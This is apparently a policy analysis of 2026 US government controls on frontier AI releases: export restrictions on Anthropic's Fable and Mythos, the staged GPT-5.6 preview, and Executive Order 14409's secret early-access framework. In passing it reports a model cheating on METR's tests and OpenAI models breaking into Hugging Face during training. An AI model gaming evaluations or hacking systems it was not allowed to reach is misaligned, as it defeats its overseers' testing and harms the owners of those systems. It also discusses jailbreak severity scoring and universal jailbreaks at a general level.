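The government could still reply that the comparison measures only what one technique extracted. Fable had all of Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and a minor bypass might lead to a more serious one. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to every capable model with safeguards. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

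Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the other two, because it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Two people could therefore disagree about the severity of the same jailbreak without either being wrong about the facts.

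Some people suspected that the administration's feud with Anthropic was behind the June order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to bar their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its publicity. OpenAI got on better with the administration, but it also had to limit its release after a government request two weeks later. This is some evidence that the models' abilities mattered,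 though Anthropic may still have been treated more harshly because of the feud.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal analysis site. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

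Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

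The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether anything leaves the country when someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable. Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But this rule applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

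BIS had taken much the same view of other software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using a program over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown notes that such a bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

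Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make each answer from Fable a release of controlled technology.

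Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested getting around the problem by treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information someone needs to develop a restricted item. This would suit a narrow order about dangerous outputs, but in his letter Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't say which restricted items their answers might help produce.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The case was still pending when the government withdrew the controls a week later. Even a legally weak order can stop a release, because the developer risks penalties from the first day and a court may take weeks or months to decide.

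The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) sets out 12 questions that two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether he had asked Anthropic to pause first, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the 2018 act required. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. His answer explained the department's procedure for letters but did not fully answer the members' question about the act.

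### How the models came back

Lutnick let Mythos 5 return first. In a letter of 26 June, he exempted the organisations on an attached list from the restrictions, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under the original restrictions.

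As a result, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use before the version with more safeguards. That order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than Fable's safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic turned it off. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

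Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. If the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, as Anthropic maintained, the extra refusals served mainly to settle a dispute. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

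The government continued to influence the release of Mythos 5 after its order ended. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with officials about giving the model to more of its Project Glasswing partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had started discussing GPT‑5.6 with the administration before Anthropic withdrew its models, and officials had been able to preview its capabilities. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had requested a limited release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the government had stepped in because GPT‑5.6 had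 "Mythos-like" capability.

The last steps came quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 24 June | Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff about the limited preview, and he and Lutnick discuss the model |
| Thursday 25 June | Altman describes the government's role in a memo to staff |
| Friday 26 June | The preview begins |
| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI announces a date for the public launch |
| Thursday 9 July | GPT‑5.6 launches publicly |

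By the time Lutnick called, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Axios' source put it more mildly, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

In both accounts, OpenAI had met a request from two White House offices, and a cabinet secretary then told it that this might not be enough. Nobody seems to have had clear authority to speak for the whole government. Lutnick's concern about other agencies seems inconsistent with the order to Anthropic, which his own department had issued 12 days earlier without an interagency review.

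The preview started two days after the call. Axios reported on 8 July that CAISI then ran more tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions (*Scoop*, 2026). On launch day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The system cards from June and July show almost the same detection rates for cyber and biological misuse. OpenAI may have made the changes before the June card, or the changes may have concerned something the cards don't measure.

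### Who chose the customers

OpenAI and the government gave several descriptions of the selection, and these imply different amounts of government control.

| Source | What it said | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public post, 26 June | The partners' participation "has been shared with the government" | OpenAI chose, and told officials |
| Altman's memo, 25 June | The government would be "approving access customer by customer" | Officials could refuse a customer |
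| OpenAI's comments to reporters, 26 June | OpenAI sent names and received feedback | OpenAI proposed, and officials responded |
| A White House official, July | Decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" | OpenAI made every decision |

The Information first reported the request and is the source for the memo. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) and WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* both describe the names and feedback. In the WIRED report, OpenAI's executives added that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers.

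These accounts are more consistent than they first seem. OpenAI drew up the list, since it sent the names. Officials then commented on individual customers, so "shared with the government" is an incomplete description. Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how OpenAI understood the arrangement, because he was telling his own staff what to expect and had less reason to be diplomatic. He also complained publicly that week about the government "picking the customers".

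These accounts don't show whether officials ever rejected a customer, which office gave the feedback, what criteria it used, or whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer over an objection. The White House official was correct about the law, since no statute or order gave the government a veto over OpenAI's customers. In practice, OpenAI treated the feedback as approval, and it had good reason to, having just seen Anthropic lose two models. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI nominated the customers and the government had an informal veto.

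### The length and cost of the delay

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when it would have launched GPT‑5.6 without the request. Around 11 June, Windows Report's *GPT-5.6 Could Release This Month, Exact Date Unclear for Now* cited a report by The Information that the model would come out in June.

The best single estimate is that the request delayed public access by 13 days, which assumes that OpenAI was otherwise ready to launch to everyone on 26 June. If OpenAI had planned to launch on 30 June, the delay was 9 days. The longest delay consistent with the report is about four weeks, if OpenAI had planned to launch on 12 June and postponed during its talks with officials. The delay could also be shorter than any of these, because developers miss their own dates and OpenAI was still using outside experts to attack the safeguards during the preview.

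The delay hurt the public most. Developers and businesses outside the preview could not use the model, and neither could security teams that might have used it to find flaws. OpenAI lost up to two weeks of sales, and Anthropic had Fable back on the market eight days before GPT‑5.6 launched. The 20 or so preview customers benefited because they had a better model than their competitors for 13 days.

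Anthropic's customers fared worse because they lost a product that some had already connected to their own software, with almost no warning and no date for its return. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically. Companies that didn't get GPT‑5.6 in June had nothing to disconnect. The government does less damage by objecting to a release before launch than after it, which is one argument for what it did with OpenAI.

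### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it acts without it. Critics say the United States acquired such a system for frontier models in June without passing a law. Ball calls it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, describes officials as repurposing existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". For 18 days, Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve any foreigner.

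The White House denies that developers need its permission to launch. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for its public launch, an official said that such decisions belonged to the companies and that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed out that Trump's executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and that tests and meetings are voluntary. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A licence requirement did exist in that case, but his wording still shows why a developer might not rely on the official position.

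Whether the charge holds for GPT‑5.6 depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Launching on 26 June would have broken no law, but OpenAI might then have received a letter like Anthropic's. According to the official account, that letter came after Anthropic declined to pause. Kessler's warning in July made the connection more explicit. A request backed by a credible threat works much like a licence requirement, except that the developer can't look up the conditions or appeal against the decision.

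John Coleman, of the free-speech group FIRE, is worried about who may use AI as well as who may sell it. He warned in The National of a future in which a few people control "an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. Officials who comment on individual customers influence who may use a tool for writing and research, which raises a somewhat different concern from an ordinary product licence. The harm from a 13-day preview for 20 organisations was small, but it would be much greater if officials did this for every major model and the previews grew longer.

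The government has a serious case for some kind of intervention. Models of this class can find and exploit software flaws, safeguards can fail, and a developer can't undo an attack by withdrawing the model. Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, and writing a regulation takes time. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of Sol also show that officials who wanted more tests before the public launch were responding to a real problem.

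That evidence supports a delay better than it supports treating the two companies differently. The government forced Fable offline over a narrow jailbreak, though testers had found no universal one, whereas it raised no further objection to Sol after 13 days, even though testers repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. There may be good explanations. Fable's underlying model was probably somewhat more capable, OpenAI made changes that it hasn't described, and officials may have seen classified evidence. But Ball's complaint is about the lack of consistent rules, and without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it applied the same standard to both models.

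The government also had a more open option under existing law. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could identify the technical characteristics that worried it and publish a control covering any model that had them. Developers could then have checked their own models before launch. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

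OpenAI gave practical reasons for complying. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and Altman told staff much the same on 24 June, when Fable had been offline for 12 days and had no return date. Suppose OpenAI thought that refusing might bring an eight-week shutdown. Waiting two weeks would then have been the better choice if the chance of a shutdown was above one in four, even before counting legal costs and angry customers. OpenAI's compliance therefore doesn't show that it agreed with the government about the risk.

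In the same post, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners who needed them. Anthropic likewise accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent procedure. Both companies were therefore objecting to how officials made decisions, not to government testing itself. Altman said after the launch that testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

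His objection to officials picking customers is harder to assess, because somebody has to pick them in any limited preview. OpenAI published no selection criteria and did not name the customers who got access, so a company it left off the list would still not have known why if the government had stayed out of the selection.

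## The US early-access framework under Executive Order 14409

Officials restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 while the government was still writing its procedure for such cases. Executive Order 14409 had given them 60 days from 2 June to produce one. They met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders have only the text of the order and a few leaked details.

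### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers early access in fewer than 400 words. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which must consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

| Part of section 3 | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
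| Benchmark, 3(a) | A classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold for "covered frontier models" | The tests, the threshold, and when officials will revise them |
| Determination, 3(a) | The NSA Director decides, after consulting other officials | How long the decision may take, and how a developer can contest it |
| Inquiry, 3(b)(i) | A developer may ask whether a model still under development counts as covered | When the developer should ask, and whether later changes to the model reopen the question |
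| Government access, 3(b)(ii) | Up to 30 days with the model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners" | What follows if officials find a problem |
| Partner selection, 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government choose the early users together | The criteria, who prevails in a disagreement, and how long the partners' stage lasts |
| No licensing, 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance | What officials may do under other laws |

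The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although OpenAI's safety framework has separate thresholds for biology.

The order leaves some doubt about whether the NSA Director sets the threshold once or judges each model. It mentions determining the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean only setting the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it as a power to designate models. That reading makes more practical sense, since somebody has to answer a developer who asks about a particular model.

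Participation is voluntary, but the threshold is secret, so a company has to contact officials to learn whether the process applies to its model. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect to approach the government.

The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, which makes it a sensible judge of how dangerous a model is. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so an unpatched flaw in widely used software can be useful to it. The order says the framework should restrict how the government uses the models it receives. Without the framework, nobody outside the process can check how strict those restrictions are.

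Section 2 of the order addresses two weaknesses of early access for defenders. The first is the slow supply of patches, which was the main limit on what Anthropic's first partners achieved. The order gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The second is that Anthropic's first list of partners left out small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to help these organisations get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

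### Thirty days before what?

Many accounts of the order describe the 30 days as a period before public release. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that developers have "up to 30 days" to submit models before releasing them to the public. The Next Web wrote that the order asks companies to submit models 30 days before release.

The order sets an earlier end point. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* correctly explains that the government's access comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government the model a week before the other partners get it and still comply.

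The sequence for a covered model is therefore:

1. The developer asks whether the model counts as covered, and the NSA Director decides. The order sets no time limit.
2. The government gets the model for up to 30 days.
3. The selected partners get the model. The order sets neither a minimum nor a maximum length for this stage.
4. The developer may release the model to the public. The order sets no date or condition for this.

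If the government takes its full 30 days and the partners then have the model for 13 days, as in the GPT‑5.6 preview, the public gets it 43 days after the government does. If the partners need 120 days to patch their software, the public waits 150 days. Under the mistaken reading, both stages would have to fit into 30 days.

The wait for designation might add no delay, because a developer can ask while it is still training the model. But a developer that asks late, or improves its model after getting an answer, could wait for weeks even if every official stays within the time limits.

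Even the 30-day limit is hard to enforce, because under section 5 the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. If officials wanted 45 days, the developer could legally release the model anyway, but it would have to consider what happened to Anthropic in June. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the order doesn't define when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they end.

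### How 90 days became 30

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited top AI executives. Trump cancelled the ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (The Daily Signal, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

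Politico published the draft the next day. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes in the signed version, both concerning early access, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order changed the draft's limit of 90 days for government early access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

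The Next Web describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory. This is hard to reconcile with Pompilio's finding in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the signed text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published.

A ninety-day review of one flagship model could have continued past the release of the next. OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT‑5.6. The cut from ninety days gives federal agencies less time to secure their own systems, but it doesn't shorten the partners' stage, in which companies outside government would patch theirs.

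### What the no-licensing clause rules out

Developers could still need a licence under the order, because section 3(c) rules out only section 3 itself as a source of authority for licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, which allowed Lutnick to use export law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The clause also did little to limit the president's power. Just Security argues that he could not have created a licensing system by order without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would have blocked the attempt.

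Supporters see the order as formalising what developers were already doing. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* traces it to schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and expects a common framework to standardise releases and improve the government's knowledge of new models. This is a fair description of the order's aims. OpenAI and Anthropic had been briefing officials and choosing early users without an agreed procedure, and a written procedure could make the process more predictable for companies with access to the text.

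### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not describe its contents and told Axios that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected to see at least some of it.

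Officials briefed companies the next day. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Axios had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

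The White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An uninvited company would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the big companies that have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the briefing. A large company can also plan a launch around the review, while a smaller rival may learn the requirements only when it has a model ready.

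Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports leaked details of the framework, which defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on which employees could use it.

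The leaked definition refers to "national security risks", which could include biological weapons, whereas the order refers only to cyber capabilities. The framework also excludes open models, although the order applies to AI models in general. Developers can't reverse the release of an open model, so a review beforehand would be especially valuable.

The framework may exclude open models partly because many of the leading ones are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That explains why officials can't review Chinese models before release, but not why they would exempt American open models, whose developers do care what the government thinks of them.

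Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August to ask for an unclassified account of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions might switch to Chinese models. Anthropic's customers had just suffered such an interruption.

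In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, Democrats were again pressing for answers about the still-secret text (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

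### Foreign governments and other partners

The question about foreign governments matters because the British government has been an important tester of American models and outside testing of GPT‑5.6 began well before its preview.

If foreign testers count as "other trusted partners", they might have to wait until the US government's exclusive preview ends. They would then test during the partners' stage, leaving the developer less time to fix what they found before release. If they count as part of the developer's own testing, they could start at once. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the exclusive US preview as part of a shift in which security officials, rather than open politics, increasingly decide who may use these models.

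Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* he worries that officials could do partisan favours. For example, they could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. He presents this as a possibility and has no evidence that it has happened.

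The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A party committee would be a strange choice of partner for that purpose, but "secure innovation" is a loose phrase, and people cannot challenge a choice on a list they have not seen. Publishing the partners' names, or at least the kinds of organisation that qualify, would remove most of this worry.

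Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power for such restrictions, with disclosure and court review. He therefore disagrees with the administration mainly about who controls the power, and less about whether the government should have it.

### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

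CBS News reported on 10 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT‑6 Astra for government review. Companies do not have to disclose whether they take part, so his statement is the main public evidence that any model has gone through the process.

He did not establish how long the review lasted. OpenAI gave Astra to the first organisations on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House briefed companies on the framework. A full 30-day review under the finished framework was therefore possible only if it began on the day of the briefing. OpenAI may also have given officials access earlier, under its existing arrangements with them.

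Astra's short partner stage complied with the order, which sets no minimum length, but it gave partners very little time to patch anything, so the public version's limits on cyber work had to provide most of the protection.

The evidence on Gemini 4 Argon is weaker, since Google could have restricted its launch for other reasons. Forlini notes that Google gave the government an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July. That makes it plausible that Google did the same with Argon, but doesn't show that it did.

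### What should stay secret

Officials have good reasons to classify the benchmark. If they published the tasks, developers could train models on them, and the scores would no longer show how a model performs on unfamiliar problems. METR's trouble with Sol's cheating shows how easily cheating can spoil a test. The tasks might also reveal attack methods or unpatched flaws known only to the NSA. If officials published the threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

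Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the tests are any good, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects. The order permits sharing assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so officials could let a few outside experts with security clearance check the tests without publishing them.

De Mooy proposes a public screen alongside the secret tests. Export rules have long worked this way. The government publishes a simple limit, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a chip, and keeps its assessment methods classified. A company can tell from the limit whether it needs to ask the government.

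The usual way to screen AI models is by the amount of computing used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods achieve more with less computing, and further training can add abilities with little extra computing. A compute threshold works best for deciding which developers must ask whether their model is covered, with the classified tests then determining whether it is.

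The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, how officials choose partners or where a developer can appeal. Before publishing the procedure, officials could remove the details that should stay secret, such as where the government stores a model and which staff can access it. They might also want to keep the procedure flexible while it is new, but they could publish it and revise it later, as developers do with their own safety frameworks.

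Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling", according to Forlini. A Semafor columnist offered a gentler explanation, that the government was withholding little because little existed yet to withhold. This was plausible in early August but became less convincing as the weeks passed, since the White House had called the framework complete.

### Who would do the testing

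The order never mentions the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. It refers only to the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, through which the Commerce Secretary is to be consulted. Yet the centre has done most of the known work. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from early May, four weeks before the order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the centre's existing evaluations.

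The centre is small for this job, with a budget of $10 million a year, or about $830,000 a month, for all its work. Between June and November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI announced at least seven models or model families that might have qualified for review: Fable 5 with Mythos 5, GPT‑5.6, 3.5 Flash Cyber, GPT‑6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6 Cyber. Giving each a full 30 days would have required 210 days of testing in a period of about 175 days, so the centre would often have had two reviews running at once, even without any models from Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

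The NSA could do some of this work, and it presumably has far more staff. If neither agency has enough people, testers could have to do less in each review to meet the 30-day limit, and a queue could build up before reviews begin because no such limit applies to designation. Outsiders would not notice either problem without published figures.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which would also give OpenAI quicker reviews.

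In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. A joint assessment with the UK of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared in July. By August, members of Congress were asking for an explanation. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars and publish the data.

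Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry about softened findings, but an administration that dislikes a company could also exaggerate a fault in that company's model. The halt on publications makes either form of interference much harder to detect. If the centre published its results, a developer or an outside researcher could at least dispute them.

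In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment to prevent models from hacking other systems and to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also promised independent outside audits, board oversight and an internal team to check those controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

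These promises cover how a company manages its own models. They don't determine when the government gets a model, who the trusted partners are or how long the public waits, so the accord fills none of the gaps in section 3. It does deal with a danger that early access can't address, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so before they had any customers. Auditors who checked a developer's controls during training might catch such a problem sooner than officials who receive the finished model.

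The accord is voluntary, like the framework, and Trump described it as "self-policing". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might then judge a careless developer by those standards. But this would happen only after harm had led to a lawsuit, and it wouldn't help a customer waiting for a model.

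Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which explains the testing centre's new name. His science adviser had until late November to propose a legal definition of the new term. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

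## What a reliable and transparent early-access process would contain

An early-access process is reliable if a developer can predict its steps and dates. It is transparent if outsiders can see the rules and check that officials and developers followed them. A process can have either quality without the other. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that he hoped to release GPT‑5.6 to the public a "couple of weeks later". The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as he had hoped, but no rule obliged officials to keep to that timing, and outsiders couldn't see what the officials were waiting for. A process could also be transparent but unreliable if a government published all its rules but could take as long as it liked.

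Axios' *AI+ Government* described US policy in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which left companies very uncertain. Tech Policy Press contrasts the executive order with government processes for drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Those processes use some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts and journalists can later examine. Frontier models come out too often for a review as long as a drug trial, but most of the requirements for a shorter process follow from what went wrong in 2026.

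### A published trigger

A developer needs to know well before launch whether a model will go through review. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so the best public guide is a post by former White House adviser David Sacks. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that the framework was only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for "incremental version numbers of existing models".

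A version number is a poor guide to how much a model's capabilities have changed. OpenAI called GPT‑5.6 a step change in capabilities, and officials restricted it, even though it was numbered like a small update to GPT‑5.5.

The European Union publishes its criteria, as Cooley points out. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold.

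Publishing a trigger for review gives developers a reason to stay just under it. As a partial remedy, Toh and Jain suggest rating a model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and letting the highest rating decide. A developer trying to escape review would then have to keep every rating low, including autonomy, which rises when a model can work for long periods or start other agents by itself.

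The drawback is that more harmless models would meet the trigger. This matters little if meeting it only requires the developer to ask the government, which must then run its secret tests and answer within two weeks, but it matters a lot if the answer can take months.

### A clock, and what happens when it runs out

Sacks wrote that government lawyers had told him the order's 30 days were calendar days, and that the limit would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases" because they could do other pre-release work at the same time.

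A month of government testing before launch may work for a developer whose model is nearly finished by then. But developers keep changing their safeguards until launch, so officials may spend the month testing a version that no customer will use. A fair testing period would start only when the testers have a working model and the agreed documents, so that a developer couldn't use up the time by sending only part of what it promised. It would also allow extra days if the developer then makes a major change.

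It is harder to decide what should happen if time runs out before the testers finish. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed different answers within eight days of each other in June. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two days later, the government forced Anthropic's own models offline.

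Khan objects that OpenAI's requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to test their models. In a busy month, developers could release several untested models to the public and still comply fully with the law.

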